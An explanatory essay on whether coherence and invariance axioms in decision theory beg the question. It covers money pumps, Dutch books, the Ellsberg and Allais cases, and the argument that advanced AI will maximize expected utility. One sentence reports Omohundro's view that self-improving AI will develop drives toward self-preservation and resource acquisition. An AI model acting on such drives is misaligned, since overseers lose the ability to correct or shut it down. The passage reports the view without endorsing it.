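# How to Tell When Coherence or Invariance Axioms Assume an Alignment Conclusion

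## What axioms, representation theorems and invariance requirements say

AI alignment is the study of how to build AI systems that pursue the aims people intend them to have. Researchers want to know how a system will behave before anyone builds it, so they often argue from mathematics. A typical argument starts with axioms, which are short conditions on an agent's choices or on a moral judgment, and uses a theorem to derive a prediction or a recommendation. *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) examines a well-known example. In this argument, the premises are that an agent whose choices violate the axioms of decision theory will accept trades that add up to a sure loss, and that highly capable AI systems will avoid such losses. The conclusion is that these systems will behave as if they maximize expected utility.

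The theorem in an argument like this is usually correct, so the dispute is about the axioms. A critic who rejects the conclusion may suspect that one of the axioms already assumes it. Philosophers call this begging the question, which means using a premise that a person who doubts the conclusion has no independent reason to accept. But an axiom can be strong without restating the conclusion, and we can only tell the difference if we know what the axioms require.

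### Preferences, lotteries and utility

A preference relation is an agent's ranking of options two at a time. The notation A ≽ B means the agent finds A at least as good as B. If A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not, the agent strictly prefers A, written A ≻ B. If both hold, the agent is indifferent, written A ~ B. If neither holds, the agent does not rank the pair.

A utility function assigns each option a number, with higher numbers for preferred options. For a short list of clearly ranked options, any numbers in the right order will do, but numbers that only give an order are not enough once the options involve risk. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), one pair of prizes has utilities 2 and 4 and another pair has 0 and 5. A coin flip over the first pair averages 3 and a coin flip over the second averages 2.5, so the first looks better. But if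 only the order matters, we could just as well replace the 5 with 10. The second flip then averages 5 and looks better, even though nothing about the agent has changed.

Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, found the way round this, which was to ask the agent about lotteries. A lottery is a set of possible outcomes with a probability attached to each. Suppose an agent prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We offer her a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery that gives Cardiff with probability p and Amsterdam otherwise. When p is close to 1 she takes the lottery, and when it is close to 0 she takes Bangkok. Say the balance point, where she is indifferent, is p = 3/4. Set the utility of Amsterdam at 0 and of Cardiff at 1. Then

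u(Bangkok) = 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 3/4.

The right-hand side is the lottery's expected utility, the probability-weighted average of the numbers assigned to its outcomes. If the balance point had been p = 1/10, Bangkok would have been assigned 0.1, making it barely better than Amsterdam.

The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. If Amsterdam is assigned 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok gets 4, which is still three quarters of the way up. The new numbers are the old ones multiplied by 4, plus 1. So only the relative distances between outcomes are meaningful. The numbers also can't be used to compare people, because two travellers can share this ranking and this balance point even if one would love to go to Cardiff and the other dislikes all three cities but dislikes Cardiff least.

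Oddly, the procedure measures utility by assuming that the agent already evaluates lotteries by their expected utility, which is what one might have wanted to establish. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* answers this worry by pointing out that the assumption can fail. An agent might prefer Bangkok to every lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, however good the odds, in which case the method cannot assign Bangkok a utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern worked out exactly which preferences let the method succeed.

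### The four axioms and the theorem

In the formulation Bales uses, A, B and C are any lotteries, and a certain outcome counts as a lottery with one prize. The lottery pA + (1 − p)C yields A with probability p and C otherwise. Both p and q lie strictly between 0 and 1.

Completeness is the axiom that any two options are ranked or exactly tied (for all A and B, A ≽ B or B ≽ A). Someone choosing between two investment funds will probably satisfy it. It is less obvious that she must either rank a programme that teaches two people to read against one that lets two people live to sixty, or be indifferent between them. Suppose she has no preference, and we add a free dictionary to the first programme. If she had been exactly indifferent, she would now prefer the first programme. If she still has no preference, she has a preferential gap, a lack of preference that survives a small improvement to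 one side, which completeness forbids. How demanding the axiom is depends on what a preference is. If preferences are nothing more than choices, a view popular among economists, completeness holds automatically, because a person made to choose will choose something. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers and decision theorists instead take preferences to be judgments that explain choices, and many of them deny that rationality requires a judgment about every pair of options.

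Transitivity is the familiar axiom that if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. If you like tea at least as much as coffee and coffee at least as much as milk, you like tea at least as much as milk. In an exercise in Schwarz's textbook, a traveller named Maurice appears to break this rule. He would choose Rome over the mountains because mountains frighten him, staying at home over Rome because sightseeing bores him, and the mountains over staying at home because staying at home would be cowardly.

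Continuity constrains preferences about extreme outcomes. It requires that if A ≻ B ≻ C, there are probabilities p and q, strictly between 0 and 1, such that pA + (1 − p)C ≻ B and B ≻ qA + (1 − q)C. Suppose A is gaining $10, B is carrying on as you are, and C is dying. Continuity then implies that you would accept a small enough chance of death to gain $10. Many people recoil from this, but they accept a small risk of death when they cross a street to pick up a $10 bill.

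Independence requires that mixing the same alternative into two options leave the preference between them unchanged. If A ≻ B, then pA + (1 − p)C ≻ pB + (1 − p)C for every C. For example, if you prefer tea to coffee, you must also prefer a coin flip between tea and water to a coin flip between coffee and water. People regularly violate this axiom, although it sounds harmless. The standard example comes from the French economist Maurice Allais. Someone draws one of a hundred numbered tickets, and the prizes are as follows.

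| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| L2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| L3 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| L4 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people prefer L2 to L1, since L2 is certain, and also prefer L3 to L4, since neither is certain and L3 has the bigger prize. But the two lotteries in each pair have the same last column, and without that column L1 is identical to L3 and L2 to L4. By independence, anyone who prefers L2 to L1 should prefer L4 to L3.

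By the VNM theorem, an agent's preferences over lotteries on a finite set of outcomes satisfy completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence if and only if there is a function u, giving each outcome a real number, such that A ≽ B exactly when the expected utility of A is at least that of B. The function is unique up to a positive affine transformation, meaning that any other function that works has the form au + b with a greater than zero. The earlier change that moved Amsterdam from 0 to 1 was a transformation of this kind.

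A result of this kind is called a representation theorem. It states that preferences obey certain axioms exactly when a certain formula can describe them. Deriving the formula from the axioms is the hard part of the proof, while deriving the axioms from the formula takes a few lines. Any two real numbers are ordered or equal, which gives completeness, and their order is transitive. The expected utility of pA + (1 − p)C is p times that of A plus (1 − p) times that of C, so when we compare it with pB + (1 − p)C, the terms involving C cancel, which gives independence. As p goes from 0 to 1, the mixture's expected utility moves continuously from C's to A's, so if B ranks between them, it must equal B's at some point, which gives continuity.

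Accepting the axioms therefore commits a person to exactly what accepting the formula does. The Allais choices illustrate this. If an expected-utility maximizer prefers L2 to L1, then 0.34 u($2,400) is greater than 0.01 u($0) + 0.33 u($2,500). If she prefers L3 to L4, the inequality is reversed. No assignment of utilities satisfies both. Gilboa, Postlewaite and colleagues (2019), in *What are axiomatizations good for?*, point out that if the choices of 78% of people in a survey are consistent with utility maximization, then the choices of the same 78% are consistent with the equivalent axioms. They see the axioms as a rhetorical device, in the sense of a legitimate way to persuade. A listener who finds it bizarre to put numbers on everything may still accept axioms such as transitivity, and the theorem then shows her that the axioms she has accepted commit her to the formula.

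A representation theorem cannot settle whether an agent ought to accept its axioms. Schwarz lays out the full argument that rational agents maximize expected utility, and the theorem supplies only one of its premises. The others are that a rational agent's preferences satisfy the axioms, and that the function the theorem delivers is the agent's real utility function and not merely a convenient summary of its preferences. Bales points out that predictions about AI don't need this last premise, because to predict a system it is enough that it acts as if it were maximizing something, whatever happens inside it. Such predictions still require some reason to expect the axioms to hold.

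### Money pumps

The most common argument that an agent must satisfy an axiom is that violating it leads to a sure loss. This is called a coherence argument, and it usually uses a money pump, which is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it worse off by its own ranking.

Suppose Maurice prefers Rome to the mountains, staying home to Rome, and the mountains to staying home. He holds a ticket to the mountains. He pays a travel agent one dollar to swap it for a ticket to Rome, another to cancel Rome and stay home, and a third to get the mountain ticket back. He now has the ticket he started with and three dollars less, and the agent can repeat the trades.

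The story works only if Maurice prefers each option enough to pay a dollar for it and does not look ahead. Gustafsson (2022) concedes in *Money-Pump Arguments*, a book-length defence of the method, that foresight blocks the basic version. If Maurice knows all three offers in advance, he sees that giving up Rome would leave him back in the mountains three dollars poorer, so he stops at Rome, having paid one dollar for something he prefers to what he had.

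Gustafsson therefore rearranges the offers. Maurice again starts with a ticket to the mountains. He may first pay a dollar to keep it and end the dealing. If he refuses, he is offered home for free, and if he refuses that, Rome for free. Maurice reasons backwards. At the last offer he would take Rome over the mountains, so the second offer is a choice between home and Rome, and he would take home. The first offer is then a choice between the mountains less a dollar and home. He prefers the mountains even at that price, so he pays, although he could have kept the same ticket for nothing by refusing all three offers. Because foresight leads him into the loss, the rearranged pump is a much better argument than the one in the travel agent's shop. It still assumes that at each point Maurice should consider only the options that remain open to him. A person who can make a plan and stick to it might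 refuse all three offers, and Gustafsson has to argue separately that this does not defeat the argument.

A money pump against cyclic preferences also falls short of proving transitivity. *The Extended Money Pump Argument* (Mongin 2012) notes that the classic argument covers only cycles of strict preference. Someone who is indifferent between A and B, and between B and C, but prefers A to C violates transitivity without any such cycle, and she may decline to trade when she is indifferent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of the pump covers this case by assuming that agents will happily trade between options they rank equally, but an opponent can reject that premise too. Incomplete preferences require a different money pump, which is more contested.

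Maurice can also reply that staying at home when the alternative was Rome differs from staying at home when he could have braved the mountains, since only the second is cowardly. On that description, he has four options and his preferences form no cycle. Gustafsson notes that if agents may split outcomes as finely as they like, every apparent violation disappears and the axioms rule nothing out. He therefore treats two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them. This solves the problem, but before anyone can apply transitivity to Maurice, they need a view about which differences a rational person may care about, and the axiom does not provide one.

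### Two readings of an invariance axiom

An invariance axiom requires a judgment to stay the same under a stated class of changes. Choosing the class means judging which cases count as the same, and what the axiom implies depends on that choice.

A redescription changes how a situation is labelled or measured but leaves every fact in place, and almost anyone will accept that judgments should stay the same under redescription. For example, 10°C and 50°F are the same temperature, so a rule for switching on the heating is broken if it gives one answer when the thermometer reads 10°C and another when it reads 50°F. Requiring the rule to give the same answer for a room at 10°C and a room at 20°C goes further, because it assumes that a real difference in temperature doesn't matter to the decision. That assumption might be right for a room used to store bricks, but it is wrong for people who want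 to be warm.

Encyclopedia.com's *Decision Theory* calls the first kind of requirement frame invariance and illustrates it with an example from the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky. In one version, you receive $300 and then choose between another $100 for sure and an even chance of $200 or nothing. In the other, you receive $500 and then choose between losing $100 for sure and an even chance of losing $200 or nothing. Both versions offer a choice between $400 for certain and an even chance of $300 or $500. People often take the sure thing in the first version and gamble in the second, which is hard to defend. Frame invariance assumes very little, but someone still has to decide whether the two descriptions fit the same facts, and Maurice's case shows how people can come to dispute that.

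An axiom that refers only to numbers can be ambiguous. If it requires that a verdict stay the same when a number doubles, the doubling could mean that the unit has been halved or that the quantity itself has grown, as when a room gets warmer. Nebel (2023), in *Ethics without numbers*, finds this ambiguity at the centre of a large literature on how to weigh one person's well-being against another's. Writers in that literature give each person a number for how well off they would be under each alternative, then require that the overall ranking of alternatives stay the same when the numbers change in certain ways, such as all doubling. The economist Amartya Sen noticed in 1977 that such conditions cannot distinguish everyone becoming better off from a change in the unit.

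One theory gives most importance to each person reaching a decent minimum, set at 10. If we halve the unit, everyone's number doubles, the minimum becomes 20, and the theory's rankings stay the same. If instead everyone's life really becomes twice as good, a person who was at 6 now clears the minimum, and the theory may well rank the alternatives differently, as its defenders would want. An axiom that requires the ranking to stay the same whenever the numbers double rules this theory out. As Nebel concludes, the arbitrariness of a scale cannot justify a constraint on how we evaluate real changes in well-being. He allows that there may be other reasons for such a constraint, and counts satisfying it as a modest advantage in a theory, but its supporters then have to argue for it on those grounds.

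The VNM theorem includes an invariance requirement. Schwarz lists it as a fifth axiom, reduction, which requires an agent to be indifferent between a lottery whose prizes are further lotteries and a single-stage lottery with the same final probabilities. If the agent cares only about the prizes, these are two descriptions of the same gamble. But an agent who enjoys the suspense of a second draw would experience them differently, and the axiom doesn't allow her preferences to reflect that enjoyment.

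### Why containment cannot be the fault

Containing the conclusion is not enough to make an axiom question-begging, because the premises of every valid argument contain its conclusion, in the sense that they cannot all be true while it is false. John Stuart Mill inferred that every syllogism begs the question, and by that standard so does every mathematical proof. Yet a shopkeeper who adds up two hundred receipts learns something from the total, even though the receipts already determined it. A partner who doubts her total can also check each receipt without first agreeing about the sum.

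The VNM axioms entail the expected utility formula just as strictly, whoever reads them. A student who has never thought about risk may find each axiom plausible and so accept a formula she would have rejected on sight. Someone who has thought hard about Allais's lotteries and still prefers L2 and L3 will recognize the independence axiom as the claim she rejects.

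## Must rational beliefs be probabilities? An older debate and five tests

The student and the defender of the Allais choices can hear the same argument, but it could change only the student's mind. Frank Jackson explained why in his 1987 book *Conditionals*, and Davies (2008) sets out Jackson's account in *Two Purposes of Arguing and Two Epistemic Projects*. Jackson distinguishes two purposes of arguing. One is teasing out, which means showing a person that her existing beliefs commit her to a conclusion she hasn't drawn. The other is convincing someone who doubts the conclusion. A speaker who wants to convince has to bring something new. On Jackson's view, she implicitly offers the listener her evidence for the premises, which the listener can then borrow.

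The borrowed evidence can support a premise for the speaker but not for the listener, because support depends on background beliefs. Evidence E supports a premise P, given background beliefs B, when Pr(P | E and B) is greater than Pr(P | B). By Jackson's definition, an argument begs the question if any sane person who doubted its conclusion would have background beliefs that made the evidence for the premises worthless.

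*Two Accounts of Begging the Question* (Ritola 2009) gives an example that fits this definition well. A man applying for a loan needs a credit reference and names Mrs Smith. The bank manager has never met Mrs Smith and asks how she can know that Mrs Smith is trustworthy. The applicant assures her that Mrs Smith is. His word is decent evidence about Mrs Smith for a friend who already trusts him, but it is no evidence for the manager, who is trying to find out whether to trust him.

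Walter Sinnott-Armstrong (1999) holds that a person's argument begs the question if her belief in a premise depends on her belief in the conclusion, or on her reason for believing the conclusion. We can't always tell this from the words. In one of Ritola's cases, a speaker infers "Jones is a bachelor" from "Jones is a man who has never married" after seeing in the municipal registers that Jones never married, and the argument is a good one. In another, the speaker once decided that Jones looked like a bachelor, inferred that he had never married, forgot where that idea came from, and now offers it as proof that Jones is a bachelor. An argument can also be circular in its wording when the speaker's belief is not. McKeon (2015), in *Inference, Circularity, and Begging the Question*, borrows Sinnott-Armstrong's example of a lawyer who presents strong evidence and then closes with "My client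 is innocent, because she is."

Ritola also defends a rival account, on which some arguments beg the question no matter who uses them, because nobody could be justified in believing a premise without first being justified in believing the conclusion. He thinks we need both accounts. But few axioms fit the rival account, since somebody could usually accept them for reasons that don't depend on the conclusion. In those cases, an axiom can beg the question only against a particular listener, and David Sanford observes in *Begging the Question* that people usually mean the charge that way.

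### The Dutch Book and its mirror image

Philosophers have argued for decades over whether the case for probabilistic beliefs begs the question. Weatherson (1999), in *Begging the Question and Bayesians*, defines a Bayesian as someone who thinks that belief comes in degrees and that consistency requires those degrees to obey the rules of probability. These degrees of confidence, called credences, range from 0 to 1. Under the disputed rule, Addition, if A and B cannot both be true, your credence in "A or B" should be the sum of your credences in A and in B. Since everyone should be certain that either p or not-p is true, Addition implies that credences in p and in not-p should add up to 1.

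Suppose Anna has credence 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and credence 0.6 that it won't. A bet on rain pays £1 if it rains and nothing if it doesn't. We assume that Anna considers 60p a fair price for this bet, and also for the opposite bet on no rain. If she buys both, she spends £1.20. Exactly one of them pays, so she gets £1 back and loses 20p whatever the weather. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch Book. There is a mathematical theorem that one exists for anybody whose credences break the rules of probability, and the Dutch Book argument concludes that rational credences obey those rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* notes that this leaves open how credences are associated with bets, and what is supposed to be wrong with a person who could be made to lose in this way.

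The philosopher Alan Hájek noticed that the credences that expose Anna to a guaranteed loss also open her to a guaranteed gain. If 60p is a fair price, she should be as willing to sell at 60p as to buy. If she sells both bets, she collects £1.20, pays out £1 on whichever bet wins, and keeps 20p whatever the weather. Hájek called this a Czech Book, and one exists for everybody who has a Dutch Book, because we can just swap the buyer and the seller. If the possible loss shows that Anna's credences are irrational, the possible gain seems to show just as well that they are good to have.

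Hájek also repaired the argument by extending it to every bet that an agent considers fair or favourable, since people accept bets at better than fair prices too. Suppose Ben's credences in rain and no rain are 0.5 each. No set of bets that he considers fair or favourable can guarantee him a loss, because by his own credences each bet has an expected value of at least zero, and so does the whole set. Anna's Dutch Book still exists, but Ben can now make a sure gain too, for example by buying both bets at 40p each. So only the possibility of a sure loss, not of a sure gain, distinguishes people who break the rules from people who obey them.

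The repair restores the asymmetry, but to show that Anna loses money, we still have to assume that she would pay 60p for the second bet after buying the first. She considers 60p a fair price for each bet on its own, but she might refuse to pay that much for the second. Once she owns the bet on rain, which she values at 60p, adding the other bet would guarantee her £1, so the second bet is worth only 40p to her.

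### Bets that are worth more together

Weatherson argues that some opponents of Addition can refuse on principle, as opposed to refusing just to avoid embarrassment, as Anna might seem to do. His main example is the theory of evidence that Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s. They hold that when you have no evidence for or against p, you should have low credence in both p and not-p, and in the extreme case zero in both.

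A Bayesian spreads one unit of confidence over individual possibilities. Dempster and Shafer spread it over sets of possibilities, so some of it can be assigned to a set without being divided among the set's members. Your credence in a claim A, written Bel(A), is the total assigned to sets whose members all make A true. If you are completely ignorant about p, you assign the whole unit to the set containing both p and not-p. Then Bel(p) and Bel(not-p) are both 0, but Bel(p or not-p) is 1, so Addition fails.

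On this theory, a person can consistently value at £Bel(A) a bet that pays £1 if A is true. When Bel(p) and Bel(not-p) are both 0, the bets on p and not-p are each worth nothing, although together they pay a certain £1. A Bayesian will object that the pair must be worth the sum of its parts. Weatherson replies that this assumes the bets are not complementary goods, like compact discs and a CD player, each of which is worth more to someone who has the other. The bet on not-p is worth 1 − 0 = £1 to someone who already holds the bet on p, but nothing to someone who holds neither. Someone who owns both bets will want at least £1 for the first one she sells, and can then give the other away without losing anything overall.

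Some defenders of the Dutch Book argument leave out the bookmaker. In David Christensen's 1996 version, Anna need not want to bet. Her credence of 0.6 merely sanctions 60p as a fair price, and Christensen argues that her credences are defective because they sanction trades that would add up to a sure loss. Patrick Maher, himself a Bayesian, answered that some of the credences Dempster and Shafer allow break the rules of probability without sanctioning any sure loss. To show that those credences are defective, Christensen needs the extra premise that trades that are fair separately are also fair together. Given what "sanction" means here, that premise is just Addition applied to bets, and a follower of Dempster and Shafer has no reason to grant it.

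### The Ellsberg urn and Weatherson's charge against Maher

Maher prefers to argue from a representation theorem. He defends nine axioms about preferences between gambles. If an agent's preferences satisfy them, there is a utility function and a probability function such that she prefers gambles with higher expected utility. Maher takes that probability function to be her credences. Unlike the VNM theorem, which starts from lotteries with known probabilities, this theorem derives the probabilities from the preferences. Weatherson argues that Maher's defence of the axioms begs the question in much the same way as the arguments Maher criticizes.

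The crucial axiom is a form of independence. If two gambles pay the same amount when some event happens, that amount should make no difference to which of them you prefer. Daniel Ellsberg's urn is a famous case in which people violate this axiom. Someone draws one ball from an urn that holds 30 yellow balls and 60 others that are red or black in unknown proportion.

| Gamble | Red | Black | Yellow | Value on Weatherson's figures |
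|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | £1 | £0 | £0 | £0 |
| g | £0 | £0 | £1 | £1/3 |
| f′ | £1 | £1 | £0 | £2/3 |
| g′ | £0 | £1 | £1 | £1/3 |

Many people prefer g to f, because they know the chance of yellow and not the chance of red. They also prefer f′ to g′, because they know the chance of "red or black" and not the chance of "black or yellow". The gambles f and g both pay nothing if the ball is black. Raising that payment to £1 turns f into f′ and g into g′, so by independence the preference should not reverse. No probabilities can explain the reversal either. Expected utility yields the first preference only if yellow is more probable than red, and the second only if "red or black" is more probable than "black or yellow", which would make red more probable than yellow.

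Dempster and Shafer's theory can accommodate these choices. We assign 1/3 to the set containing only yellow and 2/3 to the set containing red and black, without dividing the 2/3 between them. Then Bel(red) = Bel(black) = 0, Bel(red or black) = 2/3, and both Bel(yellow) and Bel(black or yellow) are 1/3. These values produce the last column of the table and therefore the popular choices. Weatherson suggests that rationality arguably requires those choices, given these credences.

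Maher can still reply that people who choose this way are irrational, and he argues for this by turning each choice into a tree. In one tree, you get nothing if the ball is black, and if it isn't black you choose between a bet on red and a bet on yellow. The other tree is identical except that a black ball brings you £1. Maher asks you to say in advance what you would choose if the ball turned out not to be black. You face the same choice in both trees, so you should give the same answer in both. In the first tree, choosing red has the payoffs of f and choosing yellow has those of g. In the second tree, the same choices have the payoffs of f′ and g′. Maher concludes that anyone who prefers g to f should prefer g′ to f′.

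Weatherson concedes that it would be irrational to answer differently in the two trees, but he objects to the step from the trees back to the table. Maher thought it uncontroversial that laying out options as a tree or as a table does not change the consequences a person values. Weatherson calls this premise Reduction (it concerns trees and tables, unlike the reduction axiom for compound lotteries) and notes that several decision theorists reject it. In the table, someone considering f′ looks at Bel(red or black), which is 2/3. In the tree, the colours come up separately, so she considers Bel(black) = 0, for the case in which she gets £1 without choosing, and Bel(red) = 0, for the case in which she has to choose and wins.

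The tree and the table can always agree only if Bel(red or black) is a function of Bel(red) and Bel(black). Nearly everyone accepts that credences in ordinary lotteries should be probabilities, and there the function is addition. So Maher has to assume that Bel(red or black) equals Bel(red) plus Bel(black), which is the rule he set out to prove.

This is a more serious charge than the complaint that Maher's premises contain his conclusion. Weatherson shows that a follower of Dempster and Shafer's view of ignorance gives her a reason to value the tree and the table differently. However, a plan to choose red in the second tree pays £1 if the ball is red or black and nothing if it is yellow, just as f′ does. On Weatherson's account, she values f′ at about 67p but has no value to assign to the plan. Someone undecided about Addition may find that implausible, which would give them some reason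 to accept Reduction that doesn't depend on already being a Bayesian.

Weatherson allows for this when he lists three replies open to Maher. Maher could say that Reduction is too obvious to need an argument, which may persuade agnostics that they were Bayesians all along but won't move the sceptics. He could look for a new argument for Reduction, though Weatherson doubts one exists. Or he could defend Bayesianism without treating credences as dispositions to bet, which Weatherson finds the most interesting option. Weatherson does not claim that Dempster and Shafer are right, and he mentions that their theory has trouble with how people should revise their credences given new evidence.

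### From the formula to the person

Even if Maher could defend all nine axioms, he would still have to connect the probability function in the theorem to what a person believes. In *Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism*, Christensen (2001) writes, "A theorem is not an argument". He calls the missing premise Representation Accuracy, which is the premise that the probabilities in the theorem are the person's actual credences. Schwarz's argument needed the corresponding premise for utilities.

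Maher answers that credences and utilities are essentially a device for interpreting preferences, so if they fit a person's preferences perfectly, there is nothing further to get right. Christensen objects that credences explain much more than choices. In his examples, an athlete plays badly because he is not confident of winning, and a character in a film grows more afraid as he becomes more confident that there is a stranger in the house. The credences that best fit a person's choices may therefore fit the rest of her psychology badly. Christensen also cites Lyle Zynda, who argued that credences that break the rules of probability can fit the same preferences equally well if we combine them with utilities in a non-standard way.

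Weatherson gives a simpler case in which a person's bets don't match his beliefs. He is more confident that Lee Harvey Oswald killed Kennedy than that the Yankees will win the next World Series, but he would rather bet on the Yankees, because nobody is likely to settle the question about Oswald and pay him. Maher had tried to handle such cases by asking biologists whether they would bet for or against evolution if extraterrestrials who had watched the earth since its formation would decide the bet. They all bet on evolution. Weatherson calls this result useless because the extraterrestrials make the claim verifiable, while the problem concerns claims that can't be verified.

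In *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, Meacham and Weisberg (2011) argue that representation theorems can neither establish what credences and utilities are nor justify the rules that credences should be probabilities and that people should maximize expected utility. They note that we could represent a bank's cash machine as a tireless human teller even though it isn't one. In another of their examples, Sherlock Holmes starts out as an expected-utility maximizer. A blow to the head then gives him the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. He now believes that a certain action would endanger Irene Adler and wants her in danger, yet he still prefers the action that keeps her safe. Because his preferences are the same, the theorem still assigns him his old credences and utilities, which no longer describe him.

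Meacham and Weisberg argue that anyone who calls Holmes's condition impossible, because preferences cannot be that independent of beliefs and desires, is adding an assumption that the theorem does not provide. If the assumption is empirical, they argue, the evidence is against it. People give in to temptations they know are bad for them, and many would leave a room to avoid a cockroach they know is harmless. If the assumption is not empirical, they argue, the resulting account of credences and utilities is uninteresting. They favour defending the rules of decision theory as we defend moral principles, by weighing considerations for and against them and comparing them with our judgments about cases.

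### The five tests

These disputes suggest five tests for an argument that starts from axioms. The opponent test draws on Jackson's definition and Weatherson's use of the charge, the mirror test on Hájek's Czech Book, and the bridge test on Meacham and Weisberg's objection. The removal and redescription tests are this report's own generalizations of steps in the dispute between Maher and Weatherson. None of these philosophers lists all five tests or uses these names.

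The opponent test is to ask whether someone who rejects the conclusion has independent reason to accept the premise. We have to choose the opponent with care, because a stubborn enough person can reject any premise. A follower of Dempster and Shafer is a good choice, since she has a worked-out theory and can say why she rejects Reduction. An argument that fails the test won't convince that opponent, but its conclusion may still be true, and it may still help us work out what its premises imply. For example, G. E. Moore argued that he had hands and that an external world therefore existed, which won't convince anyone who doubts the external world. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transmission and Transmission Failure in Epistemology*, sympathizers sometimes go further and say that such an argument can justify its conclusion even though it cannot resolve doubt.

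In the mirror test, we ask whether an argument of the same form supports the opposite conclusion equally well. The original Dutch Book argument fails, because the Czech Book is an equally good argument for breaking the rules. Zynda's alternative credences raise a similar problem for inferring a person's beliefs from the fact that a formula fits her preferences. Failing the test often doesn't defeat an argument, because its defenders can look for a difference between it and its mirror image, as Hájek did with fair-or-favourable bets. His repaired argument passes but still depends on a disputed assumption about buying bets together, so passing does not guarantee that the premises are true.

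The removal test is to drop one axiom and see what can still be proved. Maher doubts that rational preferences must be complete. Without completeness, his argument leads to a set of probability functions instead of one, but Weatherson notes that this doesn't affect their dispute, because every function in the set obeys Addition. Dropping independence has a larger effect, because credences can then violate Addition. The credences behind Weatherson's values for the four Ellsberg gambles do so, even though those values rank the gambles completely and transitively. So independence is the axiom to argue about here, not completeness. The test doesn't settle whether rational preferences must satisfy independence, and it can't single out an axiom if removing any of them blocks the conclusion.

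In the redescription test, we divide or label the options differently and check whether the conclusion still holds. Redrawing Maher's table as a tree is one such change. It alters the value that a follower of Dempster and Shafer assigns to f′, but not the value that a Bayesian assigns. This counts against the follower only if the tree and the table describe the same choice, which she denies. The test can therefore beg the question. It shows that a verdict depends on how the options are described, but whether the descriptions differ in a way that matters has to be argued separately.

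The bridge test is to ask what evidence shows that the axiom is true of the actual system the conclusion is about. The examples of Holmes and the cash machine show that a representation can fit behaviour and still misdescribe what produces it. This matters to someone who wants to know what Holmes believes. As Bales pointed out, predictions about AI don't require the representation to describe what produces the behaviour. They do require evidence that the system's choices will satisfy the axioms. If nobody has that evidence, the axioms may still be good advice, and researchers may be able to find the evidence by studying the system or its training.

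## From money pumps to the claim that advanced AI will maximize expected utility

In *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an early reason to expect that AI systems will satisfy the axioms. He argued that a system able to improve itself will converge on a design that comes from von Neumann's work in economics. He thought that a system whose preferences don't fit expected utility has vulnerabilities that make it lose resources for nothing in return, and that self-improvement will remove these vulnerabilities. He also expected self-improving systems to develop drives towards efficiency, self-preservation, acquiring resources and creativity.

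Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, popularized the argument among people who worry about AI. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), he asks why an AI would care which formalism academics like, and answers with examples of self-defeating behaviour. In one, a diner with cyclic preferences among pizza toppings loses a penny the way Maurice lost his dollars. She has followed a dominated strategy, meaning that another available strategy was better in some respect she cares about and worse in none. Yudkowsky holds that a large family of theorems supports the general point that if we can't describe an agent as maximizing expected utility, it must be following dominated strategies somewhere.

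Bales calls the two premises of this argument EXPLOITABILITY and AVOIDANCE. The first is that an agent that violates any of the four VNM axioms can be exploited by a money pump. The second is that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least roughly as capable as humans across cognitive tasks, won't be exploitable in this way. Bales rejects both premises. He also discusses the problem that, even if both were true, any behaviour would maximize some utility function unless we limit what the function can be.

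### What the cited theorems assume

The philosopher Elliott Thornley denies that Yudkowsky's family of theorems exists. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) reviews the results that writers on AI safety cite and finds none that derives expected utility from avoiding dominated strategies alone. The VNM theorem starts from the axioms and doesn't mention trades or losses. The same is true of Savage's theorem, which, like Maher's, derives an agent's probabilities from its preferences. The Dutch Book theorem does concern sure losses, but it constrains credences and allows preferences to be incomplete. Thornley also finds that Omohundro's own derivation overlooks completeness and so treats the absence of cycles as if it were transitivity.

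The complete class theorem comes closest to what Yudkowsky needs. It concerns policies, which are rules for what to do after each possible observation. One policy dominates another if it does better in some circumstances and worse in none. According to the theorem, a policy is undominated if and only if it maximizes expected utility for some assignment of nonzero probabilities to all the circumstances. The following example shows how this works when there are no observations. The numbers are utilities.

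| | Dry day | Wet day |
|---|---|---|
| No umbrella | 5 | 0 |
| Umbrella | 3 | 4 |
| Rain hat | 3 | 2 |

The umbrella dominates the hat because it is as good on a dry day and better on a wet one, so the hat is never the best choice when both kinds of weather have positive probability. If r is the probability of rain, the expected utility is 3 + r for the umbrella and 5 − 5r for going without, so the umbrella is better when r is above 1/3 and going without is better when r is below 1/3.

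The table already assumes complete preferences, which is the point in dispute, so this argument doesn't derive expected utility from common sense about dominated options alone. Every cell holds a number, and any two numbers are ordered or equal, so the agent ranks every pair of results. If the agent instead has a preferential gap between keeping its hair dry and keeping its hands free, no numbers can represent its ranking of the results, and the theorem doesn't apply. As Thornley points out, the complete class theorem starts from complete and transitive preferences, so if we run the removal test and drop completeness, the proof can't begin. Citing the theorem as evidence that advanced AI will have complete preferences begs the question.

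A commenter on Thornley's post replied with a small theorem that does start from the absence of money pumps. Suppose that for every pair of situations there is an amount, possibly negative, that the agent would pay to move from one to the other, and that no circular series of moves costs it money overall. If it would pay to move from the first situation to the second, and from the second to the third, then it would have to receive money to move from the third back to the first, or it would lose money on the full circle. The commenter acknowledged that this assumes completeness, because an agent with a price for every move can compare every pair of situations. Thornley added that the result excludes only cycles, and that the VNM theorem requires the stronger kind of transitivity that also covers indifference.

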